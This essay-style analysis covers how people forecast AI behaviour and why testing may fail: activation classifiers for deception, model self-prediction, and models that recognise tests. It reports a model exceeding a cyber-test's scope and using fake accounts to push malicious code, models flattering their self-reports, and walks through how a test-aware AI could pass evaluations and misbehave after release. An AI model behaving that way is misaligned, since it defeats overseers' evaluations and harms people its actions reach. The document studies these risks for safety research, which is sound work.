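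Predicting an AI's behavior from repeated runs could work well for short tasks. Before releasing a superhuman AI, people could run it on small questions as often as they liked. They couldn't do the same for the centuries after its release, so they would have no comparable data on how it would behave then.

Other forecasters use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses the activations from when a model reads a prompt to predict those from when it answers. Some of these forecasters are little more than a linear regression. The paper also tests the predictions on classifiers trained to recognise behaviours such as deception from real activations. Given the predicted activations instead, the classifiers could still detect these behaviours to some extent, even on new prompts.

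A weak predictor of this kind at least uses information that can change with the agent's procedure. However, another AI model labelled the answers used to test the classifiers. The experiment therefore shows that classifiers can use activations to detect deception that an outside grader recognises, but not whether they would detect a plan that had fooled the grader.

### Asking the model itself

If a model could predict its own behavior better than anyone else could, a weaker predictor could ask it what it would do. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict properties of their own responses and took the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a difficulty for this kind of inference, which is that a model may predict itself better than it predicts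 another model merely because the two differ in training data or design.

Blandfort and Pawar found very little sign of self-knowledge in models. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. On questions about harmful behaviour, they gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given only a description of the situation. Frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not measurably better, though the data could have missed a small improvement.

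A model learned to predict some of its own behaviour through further training on records of that behaviour, but the training also changed how it behaved. Its predictions therefore partly described how it had behaved before the training. This is a mild version of the problem of forecasting an agent that responds to the forecast.

A model's promise is useful evidence only if models that will keep the promise are more likely to make it than models that will break it. These results suggest that a model's statement about itself mostly reflects what it has learned about AI systems in general, adjusted to be more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, but both have much the same effect for somebody deciding whether to trust the model.

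### Models that recognise a test

All of these forecasts rely on measured behaviour. A model that can tell when it is being tested can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used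 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later investigations, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested.

A clean record would be strong evidence that a newer model had improved only if the model treated every test as real. In that case, a model with the same tendencies as Mythos 5 would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of getting through 43 runs without a single such action. A model that recognised the tests would probably have a clean record whether or not it had improved.

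Tests detect fewer untrustworthy AIs when the AIs can recognise the tests. Suppose, for example, that people release any AI that passes 20 tests. A trustworthy AI always passes, but an untrustworthy one passes a test only if it recognises that it is being tested.

| Chance of recognising each test | Untrustworthy AIs that people release | Upper limit on the humans' share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 88% |
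| 95% | 36% | 64% |
| 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | Nothing |

A long series of tests will usually catch an AI that recognises nine tests in ten, if each test is a separate chance to catch it. If the same clue reveals every test, an AI with a 90% chance of noticing it will pass the whole series about 90% of the time, however many tests people add. An untrustworthy AI can also behave well whenever it is in doubt. It then only has to recognise a real opportunity to misbehave, and its own release might be easy to recognise.

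The same uncertainty affects the forecasting experiments. In *Strangers to Themselves*, several frontier models behaved almost identically across the agent tests. They may have had no tendency to misbehave, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Judging the risk from Anthropic's models

Developers already have to make such judgements before they use or release a model, and outside reviewers have begun to check their reasoning. In March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

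Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more broadly that newer models, including Mythos 5, are very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its evidence comes from experience with earlier Anthropic models, work with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment.

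The first kind of evidence resembles the forecast from other models' behaviour, which works only if the new model is like the old ones. The alignment assessment works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test, and Anthropic says, as one of the report's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's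 internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

When reviewers judge a model safe because its capabilities are limited, their judgement depends little on the model's intentions. They would reach much the same verdict about a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one, because neither could do enough damage. Limited capability is a good reason to think that a model is safe to use today, but this reason weakens as models become more capable, and it doesn't help people choose between two models that could both take over.
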